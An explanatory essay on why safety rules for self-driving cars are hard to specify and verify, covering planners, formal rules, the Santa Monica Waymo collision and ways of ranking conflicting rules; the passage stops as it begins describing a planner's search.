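# Safety rules for self-driving cars in ambiguous situations: why they are hard to specify and verify

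## How a self-driving car chooses its path

A self-driving car's automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive it without a human at the controls. The system has to avoid hurting people, obey traffic law and reach the destination, and these aims can conflict on an ordinary street. Suppose the car comes up behind a delivery truck stopped in its lane. The road has one lane each way and a solid centre line, which drivers may not ordinarily cross. The truck's cab half hides a shape by the front bumper that may be a person waiting to step out. The car can wait until the truck moves, or it can cross the line to pass, which puts it in the oncoming lane and close to anyone standing there.

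When a truck is double-parked beside a solid line, many human drivers would slow down, look, and cross the line to go round it. Aptiv's *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some “Rule Breaking”* uses this example to argue that a car which keeps every traffic rule to the letter will not cope with city streets. Aptiv supplies driving technology and was promoting its own method of ranking rules in the essay, but the example does not depend on that method.

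### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually split the driving task into four stages, each using the results of the one before. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, describes what each sensor contributes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives the shapes of objects. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. A stored map supplies the street layout. Behind the truck, the output might be a stationary truck of a certain size, a solid line to its left, and an object at its bumper that is probably a pedestrian.

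The prediction step uses that description to forecast where everything will be over the next few seconds. A very simple forecast assumes that each road user keeps its present speed and direction. Under that assumption, a person standing at the bumper will stay there indefinitely, which a careful driver would not count on.

The planner uses these forecasts, the car's position and the map to choose the path and speed the car will follow next, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes. It produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each moment, usually covering the next few seconds. The control system then converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands.

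Many planners generate candidate trajectories, score each one and choose the best. PDM-Closed, a research planner that Le Large, Steiner and colleagues describe and build on in *Mosaic* (2026), generates fifteen by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (the centre of the lane and one metre to either side). The top entry in a simulated driving challenge, described in *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024), combines eleven paths with twelve speed profiles to produce 132 candidates. It penalises each one for sluggishness, jerky motion, straying from the reference path and coming near the predicted positions of other objects.

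The list of candidate paths matters as much as how they are scored. When a truck fills the lane, a sideways shift of one metre is not enough to get past it, so all fifteen of PDM-Closed's candidates either stay behind the truck or hit it. A rule about when to cross a solid line could not change that planner's choice, because none of its candidates crosses the line.

Le Large and colleagues pair PDM-Closed with a learned planner that does propose manoeuvres such as overtaking, and their method shows how the choice at the truck might come out. A separate check first discards any candidate that, on the simple forecast above, would cause a collision within two seconds. If nothing survives, the car brakes hard in a straight line. Otherwise each survivor gets a score, which is the product of five numbers between 0 and 1:

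total = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance

The first three numbers fall when the car overlaps another object, leaves the drivable area or drives against traffic. A zero in any of them rules out the candidate path. The progress gate falls when the car barely moves. Performance is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2).

Two candidate paths with invented values show how the scoring works. The first passes the truck and scores perfectly except for direction, where its time in the oncoming lane cuts the score to 0.5, so its total is 0.5. The second creeps up behind the truck and covers a tenth of the distance expected at the car's current speed. That gives it a progress gate of 0.5 and a progress score of 0.1, which brings its performance score to about 0.68 and its total to about 0.34. The car therefore passes the truck.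 The formula has no term for crossing the painted line, but if the first path had stayed in the oncoming lane long enough to score zero for direction, the car would have stayed behind the truck.

In simulated tests, the car was at fault in 25 crashes with either planner alone and in 16 with the collision check. Le Large and colleagues deliberately kept the check simple, and it can fail when its forecast is wrong.

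The planner then repeats the whole comparison. The driverless car in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) issues commands ten times a second; at 50 km/h it would travel about 1.4 metres between commands. So the planner can choose to pass the truck, then drop that choice a moment later if the shape at the bumper moves.

A rule is a requirement on driving that a computer can check against a trajectory. The planner can apply rules when it builds, scores or discards candidate trajectories, but only using what perception and prediction have reported. In *AI Alignment*, an account of the driverless trucks that the company Aurora develops, Bagnell (2024) observes that nobody can write the rule "don't depart the roadway" for a system that has no notion of a roadway. A rule about pedestrians likewise requires a system that can represent pedestrians. *CoSel* (2026)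 points out that a planner scoring candidates from its own car's sensors can discard the response to a hazard it does not see. If the sensors miss the pedestrian, the planner has no basis for preferring the trajectory that slows down. Perception errors thus differ greatly in importance, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes to judge them by their effect on the planner. An error of half a metre in the truck's length may not change what the car does, whereas failing to detect the pedestrian may cause it to drive past at full speed.

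Some systems don't keep the four stages separate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a Waymo executive's view that competitors increasingly rely on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single learned model goes from sensor input to driving decision. Waymo has a commercial interest in contrasting itself with these competitors. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also trains the stages together, but its system still produces an explicit list of objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo says this layer applies physical limits and traffic law, but the company does not publish the rules. The explicit list makes this check possible, because applying a rule about pedestrians requires the system to represent pedestrians.

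### Three kinds of ambiguity

The scene at the truck is ambiguous in three ways, and people who discuss such scenes often run them together.

One kind of uncertainty is about what is there. The shape at the bumper could be a person, a hand truck or an open door. The car can gather more evidence by using another sensor, looking for a few more seconds, or slowly approaching a spot where the cab no longer blocks its view. It can drive cautiously while evidence is lacking. Misclassifying an object is also a problem of this kind.

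Even if a car's perception is perfect and a person is certainly there, a rule to keep a safe distance does not specify what distance is safe. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) ask "How safe is safe?" in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of attempts to write traffic law for machines. Somebody has to interpret the words and choose a number. One group in the survey worked with lawyers on the German requirement of a "sufficient" following distance. They drew on court rulings and a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 25 metres at 50 km/h. Another group took its thresholds from records of how people drive.

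Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, argues that some rules, such as stopping at a red light, can be built into the system as fixed requirements, but that no simple set of requirements settles whether to take a tight gap when changing lanes. Aurora has the system learn the rest from expert drivers. Aurora must still interpret what counts as good driving when it chooses those experts.

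Finally, suppose the facts are certain and the required gap is exactly 1.5 metres. On this street the car cannot leave that gap while passing the person unless it crosses the line. It could obey both rules by waiting, but it would block the road. The two rules alone don't determine which one the car should break in order to pass, so designers usually rank them or write an exception for obstructed lanes into one of them.

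A remedy for one of these problems does not help with the others. Ranking people's safety far above obeying lane markings has no effect if the perception system has not detected a person, because every candidate trajectory then satisfies the top rule equally well and the planner chooses among them using lower-ranked rules. Similarly, a better camera does not make the term "safe distance" any less vague.

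### Asking a person

When the car cannot settle such a question by itself, it may be able to use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers its questions or suggests an action but does not steer it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site with oddly placed cones and sends a question about which lane they close. In harder cases the person can propose a path, which the car's own system then evaluates and may reject. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, describes a similar arrangement for Aurora's trucks. If nobody answers, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

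Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad, but Waymo's letter to Markey adds that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" once a person has looked at the scene. A car that issues ten commands a second will have issued dozens by then, so it has to avoid collisions without remote help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, and they did not watch any car continuously.

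How much these people decide is disputed. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, contends that Waymo's assistants are remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The practice of another company, May Mobility, gives his point some support. According to its letter, assistants may approve a manoeuvre that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. In the truck example, a person would then decide whether the car may cross the solid line. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can, as a last resort, drive the car directly at up to 10 mph, which is no longer remote assistance in the sense used here.

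All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report openly critical of the industry. The report also cites a federal crash investigator's finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The companies' assurance that the car will reject bad advice is weakest in cases like this, because the car can only check advice against its own evidence, and it tends to ask for help when that evidence is poor.

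### Where the system may drive

Developers can also keep a system away from situations it handles badly by limiting the conditions in which it is allowed to drive. Engineers call these operating limits the operational design domain. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for such systems. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer has to describe a system's operating limits in terms of geographic area, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, light, and other traffic.

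These limits are coarse. A company can exclude snow or freeways, but it can hardly run a taxi service in a city and exclude stopped trucks. Conditions can also change temporarily on roads that the limits permit. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day one tried to get round police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*). By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important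 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The ban covered all of the state's freeways, although the cars had misjudged only particular stretches.

### Meeting the specification and driving badly

The operating limits and the rules form the core of a specification, which describes what the car is supposed to do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes the right behaviour.

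A car can pass the first check and fail the second. Manas and colleagues imagine one that never edges forward at a junction where all four roads have stop signs. Human drivers expect a little assertiveness there and go first when a car shows none, so the car might wait at the line forever. If its specification reads "do not enter until the other drivers have given way", the car meets it, and more tests against that specification would find no fault. The specification itself is wrong, and to discover this somebody has to compare the car's behaviour with what people wanted from it. A car that waits all afternoon behind the delivery truck because its specification never allows it to cross a solid line has the same defect.

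Companies and regulators do not always use the two words this way. Waymo says in its letter that it validates, in every software release, "that the system performs as designed", which is verification as defined above. A company may therefore say it has validated its car even though no one has asked whether the design was right.

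## Turning "do not drive into pedestrians" into a testable rule

Whatever the car behind the delivery truck does about the solid line, its specification will require it not to hit the person by the bumper. Before a computer can check that requirement, an engineer has to replace the words "drive into" and "pedestrians" with things the computer can measure. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a collection of simulated tests for driving systems, write the rule as a formula:

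G[T₁, T₂] ( ∀ j ∈ V : p₀(t) ∩ pⱼ(t) = ∅ )

In the formula, p₀(t) is the outline of the car at time t, seen from above and drawn as a polygon, and pⱼ(t) is the outline of person j. The sign ∩ means the area that two outlines share and ∅ means "nothing", so together they require that the two outlines do not overlap. V is the set of all vulnerable road users in the scene, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and anyone else without a vehicle body around them, and ∀ j ∈ V means "for every person j in that set". G, short for "globally", requires everything in the brackets to hold at every moment from T₁ to T₂, the start and end of the simulated run.

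The formula belongs to signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities such as distance and speed change over time. A single moment of overlap breaks a G rule. The language also has an operator F, "eventually", for things that need to happen only once, which Chang and colleagues use for reaching the destination.

In ordinary English, "driving into" someone suggests that the car was moving and that its driver did something wrong. The formula tests only for overlap, regardless of who moved, how fast, or who was at fault. A simulator also provides the exact members of V, whereas a car on the road has to identify them through its own perception.

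### Hard cases

Suppose the car has stopped behind the truck and a man looking at his phone walks into the car's door. The outlines meet, so the run fails, although the car could hardly have behaved better. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo's car was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes the company had reported in Los Angeles County by early October. Most of the 186 involved other vehicles, but Chang and colleagues' rule for vehicle collisions has the same form and would also count them against the car.

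Exempting stationary cars would go too far in the other direction, since a car that cuts in front of a cyclist and stops dead would comply. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) instead splits the collision rule into one for collisions that are the car's fault and one for collisions that somebody else causes. This handles the case of the man and his phone, but whoever writes the rules must now define fault, which lawyers argue about even when they have video of the crash.

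If the car passes the person at the bumper at 50 km/h with ten centimetres to spare, the outlines never overlap, so the run satisfies the formula just as it would if the car had crept by two metres away. The formula measures only the outcome, which here depended largely on luck, because the same driving would have failed if the person had leaned forward to look round the truck.

When a person is lying in the road, the rule works only if the software outlines the body accurately. If the outline follows the body as it lies, driving over any part of the body produces an overlap, which correctly counts as breaking the rule. But if the software represents every pedestrian as a circle half a metre across, which is about right for someone standing, the legs stick out of the circle and the car can run over them without breaking the rule.

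Riders who fall are even harder to account for. Chang and colleagues describe a real incident in which a scooter rider in a bike lane suddenly fell onto the road in front of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane to the left and nearly entered oncoming traffic. It did not hit the rider, so it satisfied the pedestrian rule, although it left its lane. But after the fall, the rider and scooter, which had shared one outline, are two separate objects. If the software leaves the outline on the scooter, a car could hit the rider and still pass the test. If it stretches one outline over both, a car that misses the rider but clips the scooter fails as though it had hit a person. The formula also sets no limit on how fast or how closely the car may approach the rider before the fall.

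### Rules about distance, time and slowing down

Chang and colleagues' nineteen rules include the overlap rule and four others about vulnerable road users. Those four apply before any contact occurs. Each has a violation score that is zero when the car complies fully and grows as the breach gets worse.

| Rule | What it requires at every moment | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance from people off the road | The gap to each person exceeds a set distance | Largest shortfall, in metres |
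| Clearance from people on the road | The same, with its own set distance | Largest shortfall, in metres |
| Time to collision | If the car kept its velocity and the person suddenly stopped, the car would take at least a set time to reach them | Largest shortfall, in seconds |
| Slowing for a person | If the car is heading towards a person above a set speed and will soon come within a set distance, it is braking by at least a set amount | Largest shortfall in braking |

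The published rules use letters in place of specific distances, times and speeds. Suppose the required on-road clearance is 1.5 metres and the gap to a pedestrian at four successive moments is 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.5 metres. The shortfalls are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0 metres, and the score is the largest of them, 0.6. Signal temporal logic provides this kind of number with little extra work, because the margin for a G statement is its worst margin at any moment in the run.

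The clearance rule catches the near miss at 50 km/h, where the ten-centimetre gap is 1.4 metres too small. The time-to-collision rule misses it because it is calculated as if people stop where they are, and someone who stops beside the car's path will never be in front of the car. For the same reason, the rule ignores a person striding towards the path until they are in it, and treats a person who has almost finished crossing as if they had frozen in front of the car. The fourth rule partly fixes this by using the positions where the car and the person are expected to be. When the software checks a recorded run, it can look up where everyone went, but a car on the road has only its forecast.

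Clearance doesn't account for speed, so a car that leaves 1.6 metres passes the test at either 5 km/h or 50 km/h. The slowing rule helps here too, provided its distance is larger than the clearance distance. If the two are equal, a car that stays just outside that distance never has to brake.

The two clearance rules make matters worse for the stationary car. A passenger who walks up to a waiting taxi comes inside the required distance, so the run fails even without contact. The other two rules avoid this problem because a stationary car is not approaching anybody. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in recorded human judgements of driving. In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the default rules favoured a swerve to restore the gap. Most of the human judges wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. Chang and colleagues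 suggest separating breaches that the car causes from those that others cause, much as Censi and colleagues had done for collisions.

Once the threshold is settled, we still have to choose how to score violations of it. For clearance from other vehicles, Chang and colleagues use the largest shortfall, but they also try adding up all the shortfalls along the way. If one car comes 0.6 metres too close for a single moment and another comes 0.2 metres too close for ten moments in a row, the first is worse by largest shortfall (0.6 to 0.2), but the second is worse by sum (2.0 to 0.6). Neither method is obviously right, and such changes to a rule can affect how often a rule set's judgments match people's.

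### When the car cannot stop in time

All these rules are written as if the car can always comply, but sometimes it can't. Suppose a car is travelling at 7.6 m/s (17 mph). It starts braking 0.2 seconds after a person comes into view, then slows by 7 m/s every second. The delay and braking rate are illustrative and don't describe any particular product.

distance covered during the delay = 7.6 × 0.2 ≈ 1.5 m

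distance covered while braking = 7.6² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 4.1 m

The car needs about 5.6 metres to stop. If the person steps out 4 metres ahead, the delay uses up 1.52 metres and leaves 2.48 for braking. The speed v on reaching the person follows from the usual formula for steady braking:

v² = 7.6² − 2 × 7 × 2.48 ≈ 23, so v ≈ 4.8 m/s

The car hits the person at about 11 mph. If it has no room to swerve, every available trajectory breaks the overlap rule. A planner that treats the rule as a hard constraint must reject any trajectory that breaks it, so it has none left to choose.

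Driving more slowly helps, but no speed is low enough for every case. With the same delay and braking, the car could have stopped within 4 metres from about 6.2 m/s (14 mph). For a person who appears one metre ahead, it would have to be travelling at less than 6 mph. To guarantee that it would never hit anyone, however close they stepped out, the car could not move at all. A workable rule therefore has to assume limits on how suddenly people can appear, and safety proofs have to state those assumptions.

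At 4 metres, the planner can no longer avoid hitting the person, but it can still reduce the speed of the impact. The car hits the person at 4.8 m/s if it brakes as hard as it can, at about 6.5 m/s if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and at 7.6 m/s if it doesn't brake. A yes-or-no rule scores all three options as 1, meaning "broken". Because they tie on the most important rule, a less important rule decides between them. If that rule is passenger comfort, the planner chooses the smoothest ride and does not brake.

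One remedy is a fixed emergency response, such as braking in a straight line, as the planner with the two-second collision check does. That would be a good choice here, but a planner limited to a fixed response cannot compare braking with swerving.

Censi and colleagues, who worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, write rules that score every outcome, even the terrible ones, and the car has to pick the least bad. They "use no concept of infeasibility". For collisions with people, their example score is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. They say their examples are simplified and do not necessarily represent the company's products.

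Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. Suppose the person has a mass of 70 kg, is standing still, and leaves the impact moving at the car's speed. The energy transferred is then about 2,020 joules with no braking, 1,500 with gentle braking and 810 with hard braking. The three options no longer tie, so the car brakes hard. Chang and colleagues use a similar score, which adds the energy the car loses to the energy the person gains and sums the result over everyone the car hits.

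The same reasoning applies to less serious rules. Censi and colleagues begin with a limit of 45 km/h, written naively so that the score is 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 otherwise. They then offer two better versions, one that counts the time spent above the limit and another that multiplies that time by the greatest excess. Chang and colleagues instead square the greatest excess and ignore the time. Here is how the four versions score three invented drives:

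| Drive | Yes or no | Seconds above limit | Seconds × greatest excess | Greatest excess squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 km/h for 2 s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 km/h for 2 s | 1 | 2 | 50 | 625 |
| 46 km/h for 20 s | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The first column can't guide a car that must speed for a moment to get out of danger, because it treats every speed over the limit the same. The other three columns can, but they differ on which drive is worst. The long, trivial excess is worst by time alone, while the short burst at 70 is worst in the last two columns.

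Energy is also only a rough measure of injury. A 30 kg child hit by the car at 4.8 m/s gains about 350 joules, less than half the adult's 810, so a planner that followed the score and had to hit one of them would hit the child. A wheel that rolls slowly over someone lying in the road can crush them while transferring very little energy. The score does better than the formula for the man who walks into the parked car. He loses about 70 joules and the car loses none, so Chang and colleagues' score, taken literally, comes out slightly below zero. That means no violation, even though the outlines have met and the formula is false.

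### The Santa Monica collision

The 17 mph figure comes from a crash on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal transport accident investigator, published preliminary findings in March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the lane opposite the Waymo's. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

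Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's findings confirm the initial speed but don't give the speed at impact.

This run fails the overlap rule, which doesn't measure how narrow the failure was. The girl was crossing from the car's left and made contact at the right headlight, so she had already passed nearly the whole width of the car's front. If she had run slightly faster, the outlines might never have met, and the same driving would have counted as full compliance.

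Waymo says its own "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both speeds are right, the Waymo car's impact carried less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver's would have. But Waymo's post doesn't name the model or show the calculation.

The figures from the braking example show how such a difference can arise. A car that starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows from 17 mph to 6 mph by the moment of contact must have had about 5.1 metres of warning. A driver with the same warning who brakes just as hard, but starts 0.3 seconds later, would still be travelling at 14 mph at contact. If that driver had approached at 12 mph instead of 17, they would have stopped with about 40 centimetres to spare. These calculations use invented delays and braking rates and do not reconstruct the crash or Waymo's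 model. Still, they show that a comparison which starts both drivers at 17 mph leaves out differences in approach speed, which may matter more than reaction time.

Critics have focused on that point. Koopman wants to compare the car with a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the surroundings. According to *Better Than Whom?* in Changing Lanes, he means a driver who would see double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children, and would slow down before any child ran out. Waymo (2026) has since described two of its models of human drivers. The older one, NIEON, covers when a person might react to a threat. The newer one, ReD, can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids getting into the conflict. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents ReD in a peer-reviewed journal, and four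 of its seven authors work for Waymo. Making Koopman's comparison requires a model like ReD, starting well before the girl appeared.

Riggs, of the University of San Francisco, is more favourable to Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He points out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The energy calculation supports his second point. But driving more slowly than people who speed past schools does not show that 17 mph was slow enough.

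It is unclear which speed limits the car obeyed. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers from this short distance that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That inference is uncertain because the car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. If it left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph, it could have reached 17 mph within seven metres by accelerating gently. On the illustrative figures, it would have travelled about that far before it needed to react.

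The car was well under the posted limit at impact, so any duty to go slower had to come from another rule. The companion rules only partly impose one. With generous enough thresholds, the slowing rule could apply to children the car has already detected near its path, but none of the rules can make a real car slow down for a child it has not detected. To require that, a designer would have to add a rule about places where someone may be hidden, or simply about schools at drop-off time.

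The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation five days after the crash. It is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given how close it was to the school and the presence of children (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, so the investigation covers the specification as well as whether the car met it. NHTSA has asked Waymo how it identifies school zones and determines their speed limits, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

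## Deciding which rule gives way

A violation score covers only one rule, but the car behind the delivery truck has to choose between trajectories that break different rules. One passes too close to the person at the bumper, and another crosses the solid line. Engineers can compare them by adding up a penalty for each breach, forbidding some breaches outright, or ranking the rules.

### Adding up costs

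Weighting is the most common method, according to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026). An engineer gives each rule a weight, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of violation scores.

Suppose a collision with a person carries a penalty of 1,000 and each metre driven over a solid line carries a penalty of 1. If the car stays in its lane to pass the truck, it has a 1% chance of hitting the person. Passing wide removes that risk but puts the car over the line for 12 metres.

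expected cost of staying in lane = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

cost of crossing the line = 12 × 1 = 12

The planner therefore stays in lane, and accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting somebody to avoid crossing twelve metres of paint.

An engineer who noticed this would raise the penalty for a collision above 1,200, so that the car crosses the line. But how much room the car gives the person would still depend on the length of the truck. With a penalty of 1,500, the car keeps well clear of the person if that means crossing 14 metres of line, but passes close to them if it means crossing 16.

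Every fixed weight has a break-even point like this, because it sets an exchange rate between rules. With the original weights, one metre of line counts as much as a 0.1% chance of a collision. Raising the collision weight to a billion would move the break-even point past any real truck, but then a one-in-ten-million difference in the chance of a collision would count as much as 100 metres of line.

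Wongpiromsarn, a co-inventor of the rulebook, objects that adding everything into one number also hides the trade-off. She says in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that the total makes it "difficult to see why the robot chose what it did". Someone who saw only the totals 10 and 12 could not tell that the lower one included a risk to a person. Halder and colleagues also say that suitable weights vary greatly between situations, and that engineers often have to rescale the scores before adding them because one may be in metres and another in seconds.

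Some reasonable compromises can't win under any weights. Suppose three trajectories have penalties of 0 and 10, 6 and 6, and 10 and 0 on two rules. With both weights set to 1, the middle trajectory totals 12 and the others 10. Increasing either weight raises the total of one extreme trajectory, but the other's total stays lower than the compromise's.

One advantage of weighted sums is that they always produce an answer. They also suit rules that people are happy to trade against each other. Few passengers, for example, would accept any delay, however long, to avoid the slightest jolt.

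### Forbidding a breach

Engineers can instead make "do not hit anyone" a hard constraint and "do not cross the lane marking" a soft one. If a 1% risk of hitting someone counts as breaking the hard constraint, the planner rejects squeezing past the truck and crosses the line, however long the truck is.

But the planner cannot choose an option when every one breaks a hard constraint, as when someone steps out too close for the car to stop. Wongpiromsarn makes this objection in Iowa State University's article, though she also says there that safety should be "a hard limit that the system never crosses", which, taken literally, is the approach she is criticising. Her rulebooks instead rank safety first, so the planner can always choose an option.

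Hard constraints can also conflict when nobody is in danger. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) simulated a car that had to pass between a parked vehicle jutting into its lane and a moving vehicle in the next one. The rules required wider gaps at higher speeds and also set a minimum speed, so no trajectory satisfied all of them. The car only needed to slow below the minimum, but a planner that treated every rule as a hard constraint would have found no solution.

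Writing an exception for each such conflict in advance would require engineers to list all the combinations, which Halder and colleagues consider cumbersome and often impossible in practice. Xiao and colleagues still use hard constraints for the car's own limits, such as how hard it can brake and how quickly it can steer. This is safe because the car cannot follow a trajectory that exceeds those limits.

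### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues avoid both problems by ranking the rules. Each rule assigns a violation score to every possible outcome, where an outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. For any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may share a rank, or they may be left unranked relative to each other. If rule A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Mathematicians call this kind of order a preorder. Unlike a partial order, it allows two different rules to share a rank.

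The ranking of rules then induces an ordering of trajectories. Write r(x) for the violation score of trajectory x under rule r. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if this condition holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y)

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on a more important rule. If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. When every rule ranks above or below every other, the result is lexicographic order, as in a dictionary. The planner compares scores on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if the scores are exactly equal.

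In Censi and colleagues' simplest example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. Trajectory a stays in lane and hits the obstacle, while trajectory b avoids it by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, and a trajectory can make up for doing worse on one rule only by doing better on a higher one. Trajectory b does this and a does not, so b is strictly better, however far it travels over the line.

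The example assumes that nobody is coming the other way. In a planning experiment, Censi and colleagues had one vehicle appear in each lane about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could slow by at most 3.5 m/s each second, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When a single rule scored both collisions by impact speed, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, the planner kept the car in its lane, and it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

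### Leaving two rules unranked

Another example from Censi and colleagues resembles the delivery truck problem. The car meets an obstacle in its lane and can choose from four trajectories. A score of 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
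| b: squeezes past in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: crosses the boundary to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectory a is worse than all the others because only it breaks the top rule. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise identical.

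Trajectories b and c are incomparable. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and only a better score on a higher-ranked rule could make up for that. Blockage is the only rule ranked above clearance, and neither trajectory is blocked. Trajectory b is also shorter, but length ranks below clearance, so it can't compensate. Trajectory c does worse on lane keeping and has no better score on a higher-ranked rule to make up for it. The planner may therefore choose either trajectory and comply with the rulebook.

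A designer settles this by ranking the two rules. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran their planner with each ranking and a stationary vehicle ahead. The car stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher.

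Both rankings keep *a* last and *c* ahead of *d*, as the original rulebook did. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already implies. The same is true of adding a rule below all the others, or merging rules of equal rank into one, for instance as a weighted sum. But adding a rule higher up can reverse existing preferences.

Censi and colleagues think leaving some pairs of rules unranked gives manufacturers useful freedom. In Iowa State University's article, Slutsky, another of the rulebook's inventors, says a law could put avoiding harm first and let each company decide whether staying in lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. Halder and colleagues see a problem because a planner that finds several incomparable trajectories still has to pick one. If the rules on lane markings and distance from obstacles are unranked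 relative to each other, an arbitrary detail of the software could determine whether the car crosses the line.

The example is deliberately minimal, and its ranking would be dangerous at the delivery truck. Because blockage outranks clearance, squeezing past too closely ranks above waiting. That may be acceptable if the obstacle is a parked car, but not if it is a person. A designer could add a separate rule about clearance from people and rank it above blockage. Then crossing the line with plenty of room would be best, waiting would come next, and squeezing past the person would be worst.

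In 2019, Censi and colleagues said nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules, and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They proposed sorting these into about a dozen ranked groups, which is much easier than ranking all 19,900 pairs of rules.

### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

A rulebook compares trajectories but does not produce any. Xiao and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, built a planner that searches for the best one. They leave no pairs unranked, so the rules fall into classes, each above or below every other. The search works as follows:

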